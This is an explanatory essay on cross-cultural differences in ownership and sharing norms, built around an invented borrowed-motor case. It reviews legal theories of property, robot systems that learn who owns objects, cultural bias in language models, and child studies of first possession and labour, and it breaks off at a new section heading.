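# Differences in ownership and sharing norms across cultures, and what they mean for AI systems that learn about property

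## What ownership is and where societies can differ about it

Ownership is a socially recognised relation that gives a person or group rights over a thing. Researchers generally think it is a human universal, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and some of its rules may hold in every society. But societies differ over how someone comes to own a thing, whether an owner may refuse a request for it, whether owners are individuals, families or whole villages, and whether copying a song or a design wrongs anyone. Even in ancient Iraq, the legal codes of Hammurabi and Eshnunna, written more than 3,700 years ago, differed on when owners were liable for harm their property caused.

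Ownership norms matter for AI because robots and language models learn about property from data. A robot clearing a kitchen needs some idea of whose leftovers it may throw out, and people ask language models whether they may take a neighbour's ladder without permission. Here, a "learned property model" is any system that infers from data who owns a thing and what others may do with it. A model that has learned mostly from one kind of society may apply that society's rules where they don't hold. To predict where it would go wrong, we need to know which parts of ownership vary between societies.

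In an invented case, a man in a fishing village keeps an outboard motor in the shed beside his house. While he is away for a week, his cousin, who has a boat but no working motor, takes the motor from the shed. The cousin fishes with it for three days and puts it back undamaged, with less fuel in the tank. These facts do not settle whether the cousin did anything wrong, or even whose motor it is, so for now we can call the man only its holder.

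### Holding a thing, owning it and feeling that it is yours

Possession means having a thing under one's control. In *Property and the Right to Exclude*, the American legal scholar Thomas Merrill (1998) distinguishes it from property with the example of a customer reading a novel in a bookshop. The customer possesses the book, but the shop owns it until the customer pays, and after a quarter of an hour the shopkeeper may fairly tell the customer to buy it or put it down. Possession is a fact about who controls what, whereas property is a norm, and the norm usually takes precedence when the two conflict. The cousin possesses the motor while he is out fishing. A camera on the beach could record that, but not who owns the motor, because ownership depends on what other people in the village would accept.

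Lawyers and anthropologists have made the same point more generally. *Property's Relations* (Morris, 2022) recounts that, for much of the twentieth century, the dominant theory in legal scholarship was that property is a relationship between people with respect to things. The phrase "Bob's car" tends to hide this by drawing attention to Bob and the car. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* explains that the substance of Bob's ownership lies in the duties everybody else owes him concerning the car. Likewise, owning the motor is largely a matter of what the cousin and the neighbours must and must not do.

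Psychologists also distinguish between legal and psychological ownership. Legal ownership is the kind that other people recognise. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is yours, and it can arise without that recognition. For example, someone who sits at the same library table every day may come to think of it as theirs, but if they tell a stranger to move, the other readers probably won't support them. *The State of Psychological Ownership*, by Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, traces the feeling to motives such as wanting to affect one's surroundings, to have a sense of who one is, and to have a place to dwell. None of these requires anyone else's agreement. A cousin who has run the motor every season for ten years may well feel that it is partly his.

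The word "legal" can mislead here, since recognition need not come from a court. Merrill allows that people might have property in a library carrel or a particular bedroom of a shared home, if the others there acknowledge the claim and would enforce it by shunning anyone who ignored it. So a person's claim to a library seat can be only a feeling in one place and something close to property in another, even if the person behaves the same way in both, depending on whether the other readers would back the claim.

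### What an owner may do

Owners typically have the right to use a thing, exclude others from it, and transfer it by gift or sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives a slightly more detailed list for modern liberal legal systems: a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession, a power to license others, and a power to transfer the title.

The labels come from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A person has a liberty to do something when they have no duty to refrain from it. A person has a claim-right when someone else owes them a duty, so if the holder has a right to exclusive possession, the cousin has a duty to leave the motor alone. A power is the ability to change other people's duties. When the holder says "take the motor whenever you like", he uses a power to end the cousin's duty without changing who owns the motor. This matters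 to someone judging the case, because permission given last year can decide whether walking into the shed was wrong.

In 1961 the Oxford jurist A. M. Honoré went further and listed eleven standard incidents of ownership. They include the right to income from the thing (rent, if the holder hires the motor out), the right to consume or destroy it, and the right to have it back when a lease ends. Some incidents are burdens on the owner, who may not use the thing to harm others and whose creditors may take it to settle debts.

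Theorists disagree about which of these, if any, an owner must have. Merrill argues that someone has property in a scarce resource if and only if they have the right to keep others away from it. Other rights, such as the rights to sell and bequeath the resource, usually accompany this one, but in his view they don't determine whether something counts as property.

Defenders of the bundle account deny that ownership must include any particular entitlement. They argue that a person owns just the collection of entitlements that the law gives them, and that this collection changes from case to case. Their main evidence is that people have property in airspace, brand names, fishing grounds and company shares on very different terms, and that several people can hold different entitlements in one thing. In such cases, they think it is pointless to ask who the real owner is. Some also have a political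 motive, since a strong and unified idea of ownership seems to leave little room for taxes or environmental rules.

Owners of everyday movable goods, such as umbrellas and toothbrushes, seem to have much the same rights from one country to the next, which is hard to explain if ownership has no underlying concept. But defining ownership as the right to exclude others works poorly where rights overlap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common where one family may pick fruit, several families may hunt and everybody may gather firewood. None of them can exclude the others, yet all seem to have some kind of property.

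Some theorists reject both accounts. Smith (2014), in *The Thing About Exclusion*, agrees with Merrill that property has a unifying theme, but argues that the theme is how a thing mediates legal relations between people, making those relations less personal. Katz, in *Exclusion and Exclusivity in Property Law*, argues that an owner is the person with final say over what the thing is for. Others need not stay away from it, as long as what they do fits the agenda the owner has set or would be taken to have set. Other writers think the core of property is protection from harm, so crossing a boundary is a violation only if it impairs the owner's use.

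Now suppose the motor does belong to the holder. On the exclusion account, the cousin wronged him by picking it up without permission. On the harm account, the cousin wronged him only if he lost something as a result, and the missing fuel may be his only complaint. On Katz's account, the answer depends on what the holder was keeping the motor for. Three days of fishing might fit if it was there to feed the family, but not if he was saving it for a buyer.

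The bundle account is the better working description for comparing societies, whatever its merits as legal philosophy. It can represent an owner who may exclude everybody as one possible bundle among many. An observer who starts from exclusion would have to say that a motor which any relative may take is not quite property, and that prejudges the question in dispute. The bundle account does require the observer to learn more. Katz reports an argument by Merrill and Smith that legal systems favour exclusion because it requires little information, since strangers need only know that the thing isn't theirs. A learned property model could be simplified in the same way, by storing one owner per object and a rule to keep off. That would work tolerably for toothbrushes, but for the motor the model would have to guess who else may take it, which is the part that varies between societies.

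### Four questions about a property norm

A property norm is a shared rule about who may use, take, refuse, lend, give away or copy a thing. Four questions separate the ways in which such norms can differ:

1. How does a thing come to have an owner?
2. What may the owner refuse?
3. Who can be an owner?
4. What follows a breach?

If the holder bought the motor with his wages, few people anywhere would wonder how he came to own it. The case is harder if the cousin dragged it out of the lagoon years ago and left it on the beach, and the holder then spent a month making it run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions both finding a thing and making it as grounds on which a system of private property might assign it to someone. Here the finder and the maker are different people, so one society may favour whoever held the motor first and another whoever did the work.

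Whether the cousin wronged the owner by taking the motor in his absence depends on whether the owner could have refused if asked. If he could have, the cousin deprived him of a decision that was his to make, but if he could not decently have refused, the cousin only skipped a formality. Among some foraging peoples, a holder is expected not to refuse a request, a practice that anthropologists call demand sharing. Some rich countries also limit refusal by recognising a right to roam, which prevents landowners from keeping walkers off certain land. Norms can be quite specific. One might let close kin take an idle motor but not one that its owner needs that morning, or let them take the motor but not the fuel.

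The owner need not be one person. Besides private property, philosophers distinguish common property, which all members of a community may use, and collective property, whose use the community as a whole decides. Families and clans often hold land and goods under more intricate arrangements, called communal property when the recognised owner is a group whose members hold different rights of use. If a grandfather bought a motor for all his descendants, a cousin who takes it is one of its owners, though he may have taken it out of turn and his relatives may object to his using the fuel.

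Societies can also differ in how they respond when someone violates ownership. Merrill reports general agreement that property requires some institution ready to enforce it, usually the state, though social pressure may be enough. The factory owner in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example can call the police to evict workers who occupy the plant, at public expense. In the village, the holder might only tease his cousin or ask for some of the fish, or he might go to the elders or report a theft. Two societies can agree that the cousin did wrong, yet one may treat it as a debt of a few litres of petrol and the other as a crime. Where relatives have a claim on idle tools, a holder who padlocks the shed is the one at fault.

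### The same owner and a different verdict

Because the questions are separate, two societies can answer some the same way and others differently. Here are two imaginary villages in which the holder bought the motor himself.

| Question | First village | Second village |
|---|---|---|
| How did the motor come to have an owner? | The holder bought it | The holder bought it |
| Who is the owner? | The holder alone | The holder alone |
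| What may he refuse? | Any use, by anyone | Sale or permanent removal, but not a cousin's use while the motor is idle |
| What follows from the cousin's trip? | An apology and fuel, or a complaint to the police | Nothing, unless the motor comes back broken |

Everyone in both villages would name the same owner, but the cousin did wrong only in the first. A learned property model that was asked who owns the motor would therefore give the correct answer in both places. If the model then inferred that the cousin stole the motor because it belongs to the holder, it would be wrong in the second village, and the ownership question would not have revealed this error.

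Matching verdicts can be just as uninformative, because people can reach them for different reasons. In a third village, people would also clear the cousin, but because the motor belongs to the whole family. The holder there would need his relatives' consent to sell it, while in the second village he may sell it on his own authority.

### WEIRD populations

Most psychological data come from WEIRD populations, meaning Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ones. In *The Weirdest People in the World*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009) cite a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's population. Many of those subjects were undergraduates. This narrowness matters because, in the comparisons the paper reviews, such people often fall at the edge of the human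 range. Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to have many traits in common, but argue that studying one unusual group cannot show which traits those are. If American students share an intuition about ownership, then, testing more American students will not show whether it is universal or local.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) notes that language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which tends to reflect WEIRD countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found that when they named no society, three of four models gave ratings of everyday behaviour that were closest to their ratings for the United States. A model trained on such text might assume that an owner may always refuse, and so call the cousin a thief in the second village as well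 as the first.

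## How a machine learns who owns what

A robot new to a shared kitchen has no list of who owns the mugs, but it can see where each mug is and who drinks from it, and it can register complaints. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that used this kind of evidence to infer likely owners and learn rules about owned things, and ran it on Baxter, a two-armed robot. Newer robots see far better, but this system is a good place to start because its assumptions are explicit.

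### Owners, prohibitions and exceptions

The system records ownership as a graph that links people to objects, and each link has a probability that the person owns the object. A mug might be linked to Alexis with a probability of 0.8 and to Blake with 0.3. The probabilities can add up to more than 1 because two people may own the mug together. If both of them claim it, the system stores them as joint owners.

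The rules are short logical statements such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which stops the robot from throwing away anything that has an owner. Their conditions can refer only to who owns an object, its colour, the area it lies in and a few other things a robot can readily perceive. Rules can only forbid actions, and the robot may do anything that no rule forbids. A separate database records what is allowed or forbidden for particular objects, so Blake can let the robot move all his things except a favourite pencil.

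Uncertainty about who owns an object carries over to the rules about owned objects. Suppose Alexis is the only person around, and the robot puts the chance that a wallet is hers at 75%. The rule against throwing away owned things then applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that value is above a threshold set by the user, and throws it away otherwise.

### What one reprimand can teach

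Tan and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that Casey owns the mug, that the robot must not pick it up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason, and the system can use all three pieces of information.

To learn a rule from a forbidden action, the system starts with a blanket ban on that action. It then adds conditions so that the rule still covers the forbidden object but as few permitted objects as possible. When someone permits an action that a rule forbids, the system looks for conditions that pick out the permitted case and makes that case an exception. People can also state a rule outright, and the system can learn it from a single statement. It may narrow the stated rule to fit earlier examples, since "Don't touch my stuff!" often means "while I'm using it", but it does not widen the rule to cover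 everyone's stuff.

For objects that nobody has claimed, the system predicts owners from the object's position, its colour and the last time each person handled it. It fits a separate predictor for each person using kernel logistic regression, a statistical method that here gives similar objects similar probabilities of belonging to that person.

Reprimands can then revise these predictions through Bayes' rule:

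P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot gives a cup a 0.5 chance of belonging to Alexis and a 0.5 chance of having no owner, and its only rule is against throwing away owned things. The probability that throwing the cup away is forbidden is 1 if Alexis owns it and 0.5 overall, because the rule applies only if the cup has an owner. When Alexis stops the robot from throwing the cup away, the probability that Alexis owns it rises to 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. If the cup is red and there is also a rule against throwing away red things, throwing it away is forbidden whether or not Alexis owns it. The denominator is then 1, so the probability that Alexis owns the cup stays at 0.5.

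So when someone reprimands the robot, what it learns about owners depends on the rules it already has. But it is learning those rules at the same time, so an unexpected "no" could mean either that the object has an owner or that there is a rule the robot has not learned yet. Tan and colleagues would have preferred to infer rules and owners jointly, but they had no principled way to say in advance which rules were likely, so they used a cutoff. If more than 10% of people's verdicts conflict with the current rules, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its estimates of who owns what.

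This is a reasonable stopgap, but it could go wrong when a robot moves to a new society. For example, a ritual bowl might belong to nobody, and nobody may touch it. If the robot's only rule about touching things concerns ownership, it would conclude from a single reprimand that the bowl has an owner.

### How well it worked

The main tests took place in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn rules that forbade throwing away any owned block, picking up the second agent's blocks, and collecting red blocks. With permission verdicts on every block and certain knowledge of the owners, the learned rules predicted 99.5% of permissions correctly. With verdicts on a quarter of the blocks and uncertain knowledge of the owners, they predicted 76.1% correctly, compared with 58.3% for a baseline that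 treats every action as permitted.

After learning who owned half the blocks, the system predicted the owners of the rest with about 90% accuracy. However, the simulation placed each agent's blocks near one another and had owners handle them far more often than other agents did, and the predictor relies on those patterns. Prediction would be much harder in a household where relatives pass tools around.

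In a further test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and was corrected after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot with no norms. When the task was to collect blocks, it again made 6.3 mistakes, compared with 8.75 for the robot with no norms. Its rules in the collecting task were 97.5% accurate even though its ownership estimates were only 34.4% accurate, because the corrections named owners only where ownership affected whether an action was allowed.

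Tan and colleagues note that their robot learns norms only for its own actions. It could not learn, for example, what the cousin may do with the motor. They also note that it cannot represent norms that unfold over time, such as those for borrowing.

### Asking people, or watching them

A robot can also learn who owns what by asking people. *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects* (Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) describes ActOwL, a system that chooses its questions to learn as much as possible from each answer. It treats each object's owner as a hidden variable that affects where the object lies, what it looks like and what people reply when the robot asks about it. In this model, one person's belongings are likely to lie close together and look alike.

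Before asking anything, ActOwL has a language model sort the objects into "owned" and "shared". It enters the results as if a user had supplied them and drops the shared objects from its list of questions. For each remaining object, it simulates possible answers and calculates the information gain, which is how much they would reduce its uncertainty. It picks the object *a* with the largest gain, IG(Z; Wₐ | W), where Z is the set of unknowns, W is the observations so far and Wₐ is the answer it might get about *a*. It then asks about that object in ordinary language, updates its own model with the reply and chooses again.

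In a simulated home with 12 objects, Hashimoto and colleagues' full system grouped objects by owner more accurately than any of the alternatives they tried. With 20 objects, it did worse than a version without the language model. The language model had classed individually owned boxes as shared, so the robot never asked about them. In a real laboratory with seven users and 48 objects, the full system matched or beat the version without the language model while asking fewer questions.

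The box error came from general knowledge about what people share. On Hashimoto and colleagues' project page, an example prompt is about whether a red mug is more likely to be shared or individually owned "in a typical household", but households differ on this. The researchers warn that sorting items as shared or owned may vary between cultures. An error in this sorting is hard to undo because the question that would have exposed it is never asked.

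In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) followed ActOwL with a system called COIN. It gives a language model each person's household role and a history of who has used what, and the model scores every candidate owner. COIN then applies conformal prediction, a method that uses objects with known owners to work out how low a true owner's score tends to fall. Everyone who scores above that level stays in the set of plausible owners, and the robot asks about objects that remain uncertain. *Whose Is This?* states that the set will contain all the true owners at least 80% of the time. But the calibration uses only the highest-scoring true owner, so for a jointly owned object the guarantee covers only one owner.

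Hashimoto and colleagues tested COIN on a simulated family of three with 34 objects. It found the exact set of owners for 98.8% of objects after asking about 28 questions. Without questions it scored 57.4%, slightly below the 58.8% from naming the last person to use each object. That rule scored only 11% on objects that several people used about equally. When they removed the family roles but kept the questions, accuracy barely changed and the robot needed about 33 questions. So most of the accuracy came from asking questions, and the background information mainly reduced the number needed by a few.

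The robot in *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) learns who owns what without asking people. It watches who handles each object, and a language model decides whether the object belongs to one person, is shared or has an unknown owner. Drinking from a mug counts as stronger evidence than standing near it. On three hours of sitcom footage, the system answered about 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that borrowed objects remain difficult. A robot that observed the fishing village for only the three days after the cousin took the motor could reasonably conclude that he owned it.

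These three systems are built to find "my cup", so they learn who owns an object but not the rules for using it, such as whether someone else may drink from the cup.

### Learning from text

A language model, by contrast, learns about property by adjusting a very large number of internal weights to predict text, much of which describes people buying, lending, stealing and arguing over things. Developers usually then train it further on people's judgments of its answers. The resulting model can answer almost any property question, including ones about borrowing and inheritance that Tan and colleagues' rules cannot express. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns That?* that the work on robots leaves open how closely such answers match people's own.

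A language model's general knowledge does not include who owns a particular mug, so ActOwL and COIN use the model for what is typical and rely on questions and observation for the rest. A language model is also harder to correct than the Baxter system, where someone who objects to a rule can read it and replace it. Telling a language model "we share mugs here" can change its answers while that sentence is in the prompt, but it does not change the model's weights.

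Text may also be a skewed record of property norms, because people have much more reason to write about a theft or a quarrel over a fence than about a cousin borrowing a motor without anyone minding.

### Where culture enters

A learner like Baxter's can learn a culture's norms only if its rules can contain the right conditions from the start. In the second imaginary village, a cousin may use the motor while it is idle. To learn that norm, a system needs a condition for kinship and another for whether the owner needs the thing. Tan and colleagues' published examples include colour and area but neither of these. If the system were shown permitted and forbidden takings from that village, it would search for the best rule it could express, and might conclude that motors in the shed are off limits and motors on the beach are not. ActOwL is similarly limited because it treats each object as belonging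 to one person or to everyone. The ActOwL paper says that the system cannot represent ownership by a group within the household.

What a robot learns about ownership also depends on who teaches it. In one demonstration, Baxter refused a newcomer's order to throw away an object it had linked to the first user, but threw it away after the newcomer claimed to be the only owner. ActOwL assumes that people's answers are always accurate and consistent. If a family disputes who owns the motor, either system would learn the answer of whoever spoke to it, and the person at home when the robot asks may be the one with the strongest interest in claiming it.

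Learning from many people does not remove the problem. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, designed software agents that infer norms by watching others follow and break them. The agents assume that most others follow one shared set of norms. This assumption lets newcomers learn quickly, and it may be close to true within one village. It is false in a block of flats that houses people from both villages, and an agent that relied on it there could settle on a rule that neither group accepts.

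Culture also affects the likelihoods, the probabilities a learner assigns to what people would do if a thing had an owner. The likelihoods are easy to overlook because they determine what the robot learns when nothing happens.

### What silence is evidence of

In the block-clearing and collecting tests, the robot stored its own prediction as a confirmed example whenever nobody corrected it. That was safe because the simulation corrected every mistake. People don't, so a more careful learner would treat silence as uncertain evidence that its prediction was right.

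The following numbers are illustrative. A robot takes a tool from a bench in front of anyone who might own it. Beforehand, the probability that the tool has an owner is 0.5. Owners here nearly always object, so P(silence | owned) = 0.1. If nobody owns the tool, objections are rare, so P(silence | unowned) = 0.95. Nobody objects, and Bayes' rule gives

P(owned | silence) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10

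Now put the same robot in a place where owners rarely object, so that P(silence | owned) = 0.8:

P(owned | silence) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

A single unopposed taking is nearly conclusive evidence in the first of the two places but almost worthless in the second. If each taking counts as independent evidence, the robot would need 13 in a row in the second place to bring the probability down to 0.10.

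The error becomes serious when a robot uses the first place's likelihood in the second. Suppose it takes the tool five times and someone objects once. It would put the chance that the tool has an owner at about 0.2% using the first place's 0.1, but at about 67% using the second place's 0.8.

Nobody seems to have measured these probabilities for property across societies, but there is evidence that reactions to other violations differ. Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, studied 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. The Chinese participants reported more social control over people who behaved uncivilly than the British participants did. Because the study concerned incivility, it provides little evidence about how often people object to a borrowed tool, but it is a reason not to use one objection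 rate everywhere.

Human observers also draw conclusions from a lack of reaction. In *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, participants thought a violation most likely when a group looked angry and least likely when it looked neutral. Anger was a stronger sign of a violation than sadness in Germany, Israel and the United States, but the two did not differ in Greece.

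The meaning of a trainer's silence can depend on the trainer's instructions. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), Cederborg and colleagues told some human trainers that a learning program would take their silence as approval, and told others that the program would take it as disapproval. To perform well, the program had to interpret each trainer's silence in the way that trainer had been told it would.

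A robot might try to learn the local objection rate by taking more things. Suppose it takes a thousand different tools once each, and nobody objects 86% of the time. If people object to the taking of unowned tools 5% of the time, as before, this result fits with a place where about 11% of tools have owners and those owners object nine times in ten. It fits just as well with a place where 60% of tools have owners who object one time in five. Taking another ten thousand tools would measure the 86% more precisely, but the robot still couldn't tell which explanation was right. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different states of the world predict the same data. Taking the same tools repeatedly would help in this case, because if the first explanation were right, a few tools would draw an objection nearly every time.

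But repetition would not reveal why an owner stays silent. The tool may have no owner. It may have an owner who is not entitled to refuse, as with demand sharing among some foragers. Or the owner may resent the taking and keep quiet, perhaps out of politeness or fear. Suppose that owners who cannot refuse and owners who are resentful both stay silent with probability *s*. After *n* silent takings,

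P(cannot refuse) / P(resents it) = (sⁿ / sⁿ) × the same ratio before the first taking

The *sⁿ* terms cancel, so the ratio stays the same however large *n* becomes. If an owner who cannot refuse is as quiet as the bystanders around an unowned tool, the machine cannot use silence to tell those two cases apart either.

The robot should act differently in each case. It could use an unowned tool and throw it away. If the owner cannot refuse, it could use the tool but should return it, and if the owner resents the taking, it should have left the tool on the bench. The owner may show resentment only later and somewhere else. In *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures*, participants rated gossip, ostracism, confrontation and doing nothing as possible responses to a violation. A robot that checks for objections only when it takes the tool would miss any later gossip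 or ostracism and record that nobody objected.

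## How people in different societies decide who owns a thing

A robot new to a village can learn little about ownership from people's silence, so it has to start with some assumptions about how people come to own things. One possible assumption is the first possession rule, that whoever held a thing first owns it. Courts have relied on this rule. Li, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese preschoolers’ ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic*, give the example of Pierson v. Post, an American case from 1805 in which one man shot a fox that another was chasing, and the court awarded the fox to the man who shot it. Young children seem to use the rule too. When preschoolers in Canada, England and Germany watch two people play with a toy one after the other, they often say the toy belongs to the first person.

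If people everywhere assigned ownership by first possession, a robot could apply that rule in any society without learning local norms first. Psychologists have tested first possession and several competing grounds for ownership in societies that differ a good deal in wealth and way of life. Most participants have been children, partly because the researchers want to know which ideas about ownership appear early everywhere and which depend on how a child grows up.

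### A disputed toy in seven places

Rochat, Robbins and colleagues (2014), in *Ownership reasoning in children across cultures*, tested 176 three- and five-year-olds in seven groups. Two groups lived in Atlanta, one middle-class and one from poorer inner-city families. A third attended a university nursery in Shanghai, and a fourth lived in a village of about 1,000 people on the island of Motalava in Vanuatu. The other three groups, all in Brazil, were children of well-off families in Rio de Janeiro, children from a slum, and street children in Recife who lived without adult supervision.

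Every child heard five stories in which two dolls go for a walk, find a toy and fight over it, each shouting that it is theirs. The experimenter then asked whose toy it was, who should have it, and whether the child could give it to the doll. The reason for favouring one doll differed between stories.

| Ground | The doll that the researchers expected children to favour | Children who said the toy was that doll's |
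|---|---|---|
| Creation | Spent all day building and painting the toy | 83.6% |
| Familiarity | Lives near the toy and sees it every morning | 75.8% |
| Relative wealth | Has no toys, while the other has many | 66.0% |
| First contact | Grabbed the toy first, after the other saw it first | 47.6% |
| None | Sits on the child's left | 53.4% |

Children agreed most on the rule that whoever makes a thing owns it. By age five, most children in every group said that the toy belonged to its maker, from 11 of 14 in Vanuatu to all of them in the well-off Rio group. Three-year-olds mostly answered at chance, except in middle-class Atlanta and Shanghai, where about 85% already chose the maker. The five-year-olds' preference fell just short of statistical significance in Vanuatu and in the two poorer Brazilian groups. But each site had only 9 to 17 five-year-olds, so this is weak evidence that children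 there give less weight to who made the toy.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the making itself. Rochat and colleagues point out that someone who builds a toy has also handled it first and knows it best, and that the three cues may add up.

Researchers had expected first contact to vary least across cultures, but children's answers to that story were no better than chance in any group, probably because of the story itself. One doll spots the toy from far away and calls out, while the other, who is closer but couldn't see it, gets there and grabs it. Each doll has a claim to be first, so a roughly even split suggests that children disagree about what being first means, and does not show that they ignore who was first. Children who chose the doll that saw the toy usually gave the same answer to the later questions, but most of those who chose the doll that grabbed it did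 not.

Familiarity had a stronger effect on answers to the first question, but the children who named the familiar doll often switched on the follow-up questions. When the dolls differed in wealth, only the five-year-olds in middle-class Atlanta and Shanghai clearly favoured the poor doll, at about 86% in each, and the Shanghai result was statistically marginal. Among three-year-olds in Shanghai, the figure was 43%.

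Rochat and colleagues then repeated each story with a toy that came apart into equal halves, so a child could settle the dispute by giving one half to each doll. In Shanghai, 42% of the children split a toy at least once, compared with 3.4% in Vanuatu and 5.4% among the street children. The researchers had predicted that the village children in Vanuatu would split toys most, because earlier work had found that children in small rural communities shared more equally.

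The researchers explain the Vanuatu result by saying that children there would not dare pull apart something an adult had given them, especially with another adult watching. The team's advisers on the island agreed. Also, a man from their own village tested these children, whereas an unfamiliar woman tested those elsewhere. So the 3.4% may have more to do with respect for adults than with sharing, in which case a property model trained on such answers would record the wrong norm.

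### Who had it first

*Late emergence of the first possession heuristic* (Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello, 2015) tested first possession more directly. The participants were 112 Kikuyu children aged five to nine, from a farming area near Mount Kenya, and 24 five-year-olds in Leipzig. Most families in the Kikuyu area own land, but children own very little. Siblings share clothes, and most toys are home-made, such as balls of rags. Both groups watched silent videos. In each of six test videos, a woman plays briefly with a ball or a necklace and passes it to a second woman, who plays with it and then puts it down between them. The children had to point to the owner.

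Kanngiesser and colleagues counted a child as following the first possession rule if they chose the first holder in at least five of the six videos. By that standard, 14% of Kikuyu five-year-olds followed it, compared with 54% of German five-year-olds. Kikuyu children caught up by age nine, when 50% followed the rule. The younger Kikuyu children didn't consistently choose the second woman either, and most gave mixed answers.

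To check whether the children had lost track of who held the object first, the researchers went back five months later and asked 20 of the five-year-olds to identify the first holder in the same kind of video. They were right 81% of the time, so they could remember the first holder but did not treat her as the owner.

The difference between the two countries is easy to overstate. It barely reached statistical significance among five-year-olds, and the German children's average score was not clearly above chance. Among both German five-year-olds and older Kikuyu children, the preference for the first holder was stronger with balls than with necklaces, for unknown reasons. About half of the German children did not follow the first-holder rule, so it would be an unreliable assumption for a robot even in Leipzig.

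Kanngiesser and colleagues speculate that children with few belongings get less practice at controlling who uses what, and so learn the rule later. Another possibility is that holding a thing is poor evidence of owning it in a home where clothes and toys pass between siblings. That would make the younger Kikuyu children's caution sensible, but it doesn't explain why nine-year-olds from the same area are less cautious. The researchers also note that the children were judging strangers on a screen. The children might well insist on first possession in their own quarrels.

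A study from Papua suggests that the rule may combine two ideas. *Ownership-attributing intuitions are cross-culturally shared* (2024) reports tests with 79 children, with an average age of seven, from the Dani, an indigenous Papuan people. Like Western children in earlier studies, they inferred ownership from three cues: who controls permission to use a thing, whose territory it is in, and whether it is made by people or occurs naturally. They did not infer that the first person they saw with an object owned it. But when two people pursued the same thing, the children favoured the one who got it over the one who started pursuing it first, as the court did in the case of the fox.

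Calling the first person seen with a ball its owner is a guess about the past, since they may have borrowed it a minute earlier. Catching a wild fox raises a different question, which is whether taking a thing that had no owner makes it yours. People could accept that it does and still refuse to guess that whoever is holding a ball owns it. The Kenyan videos partly tested this distinction, because the first woman arrived with the object in half of them and picked it up from the ground in the other half. The children's answers did not differ between the two versions, but she then passed the object on in both, which may have blurred the contrast.

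The distinction matters in practice for robots like those in the last section, which treated seeing a person with an object as evidence that the person owned it. The Dani and Kikuyu results suggest that people differ in how much they infer from such sightings.

### Finding a thing or making something of it

In the harder case of the outboard motor, the cousin dragged it out of the lagoon and the holder then spent a month making it run. Li and colleagues gave 408 preschoolers in Kunming, China, a simpler version. In one story, two girls at the seaside both want a shell that one of them has found. The other girl then makes it into a whistle, and both want that too. In a second story, one boy finds a piece of wood and another carves it into a falcon.

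When the shell was still just a shell, children of every age from three to six gave it to the finder. This conflicts with what Rochat and colleagues found in Shanghai, but in Li and colleagues' stories only one character could claim to have been first. The questions also differed, since Li and colleagues asked who should get the shell and who could take it home, but never directly asked whose it was.

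Once the other girl had made the shell into a whistle, the answers depended on age. Three-year-olds still favoured the finder, four-year-olds were evenly divided, and five- and six-year-olds gave the whistle to the girl who made it. To check whether the older children were just favouring whoever did something to the shell last, a second study added a version in which the other child only plays with the object. No age group gave it to the player.

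Results from other countries only partly match these. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which four-year-olds in China, Japan and Britain watched a person and a robot handle a sheet of paper. In all three countries, the children said the sheet belonged to the first to hold it. When the second drew a picture on it, most British children switched to the second, while Chinese and Japanese children favoured neither. In a study that also used stories about discovery, Argentine children aged four to eight still favoured the finder over the maker.

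*The effect of labour on ownership decisions in two cultures* (2014) is unusual because it includes adults as well as preschoolers. In its first experiment, Japanese participants made objects themselves, and the preschoolers assigned ownership to the maker but the adults did not. In the second, participants watched videos of a dispute between the owner of some materials and someone who had made a new object from them. The Japanese adults favoured the maker in this experiment, but the Japanese preschoolers did not. British preschoolers and adults both favoured the maker.

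The study's conclusion that creative labour influences ownership judgements outside the West as well seems right. But the age trend in Japan reversed between the two tasks, a change as large as any difference between the two countries. The first task alone, in which participants were the makers, would have suggested that Japanese people reward labour less as they get older, while the second, in which they watched someone else make something, would have suggested the opposite.

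The first person's claim also matters. Li and colleagues point out that many experiments on labour tell participants at the start that somebody owns the material, so the maker is competing with an established owner and not just a finder. In one such study, American adults said a gold artwork belonged to the man who had shaped it from another man's gold. But in another, American adults and teenagers thought that a boy who carved a borrowed piece of wood into an eagle did not become its owner. Borrowing implies a promise to return the thing, which might explain the difference.

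People in most of these places give some weight to making a thing, and *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* reports that American and Chinese five-year-olds also agree that it is wrong to copy someone else's ideas. Societies differ in how much labour it takes to override an earlier claim. The Kunming five-year-olds would presumably give the repaired motor to the holder, and the Argentine children might give it to the cousin. A learned model of property therefore has to include both the grounds for ownership and how the people around the system rank them, including whether those people treat a month's repair as more like carving a falcon or more like playing with the wood.

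### When the owner is out of the room

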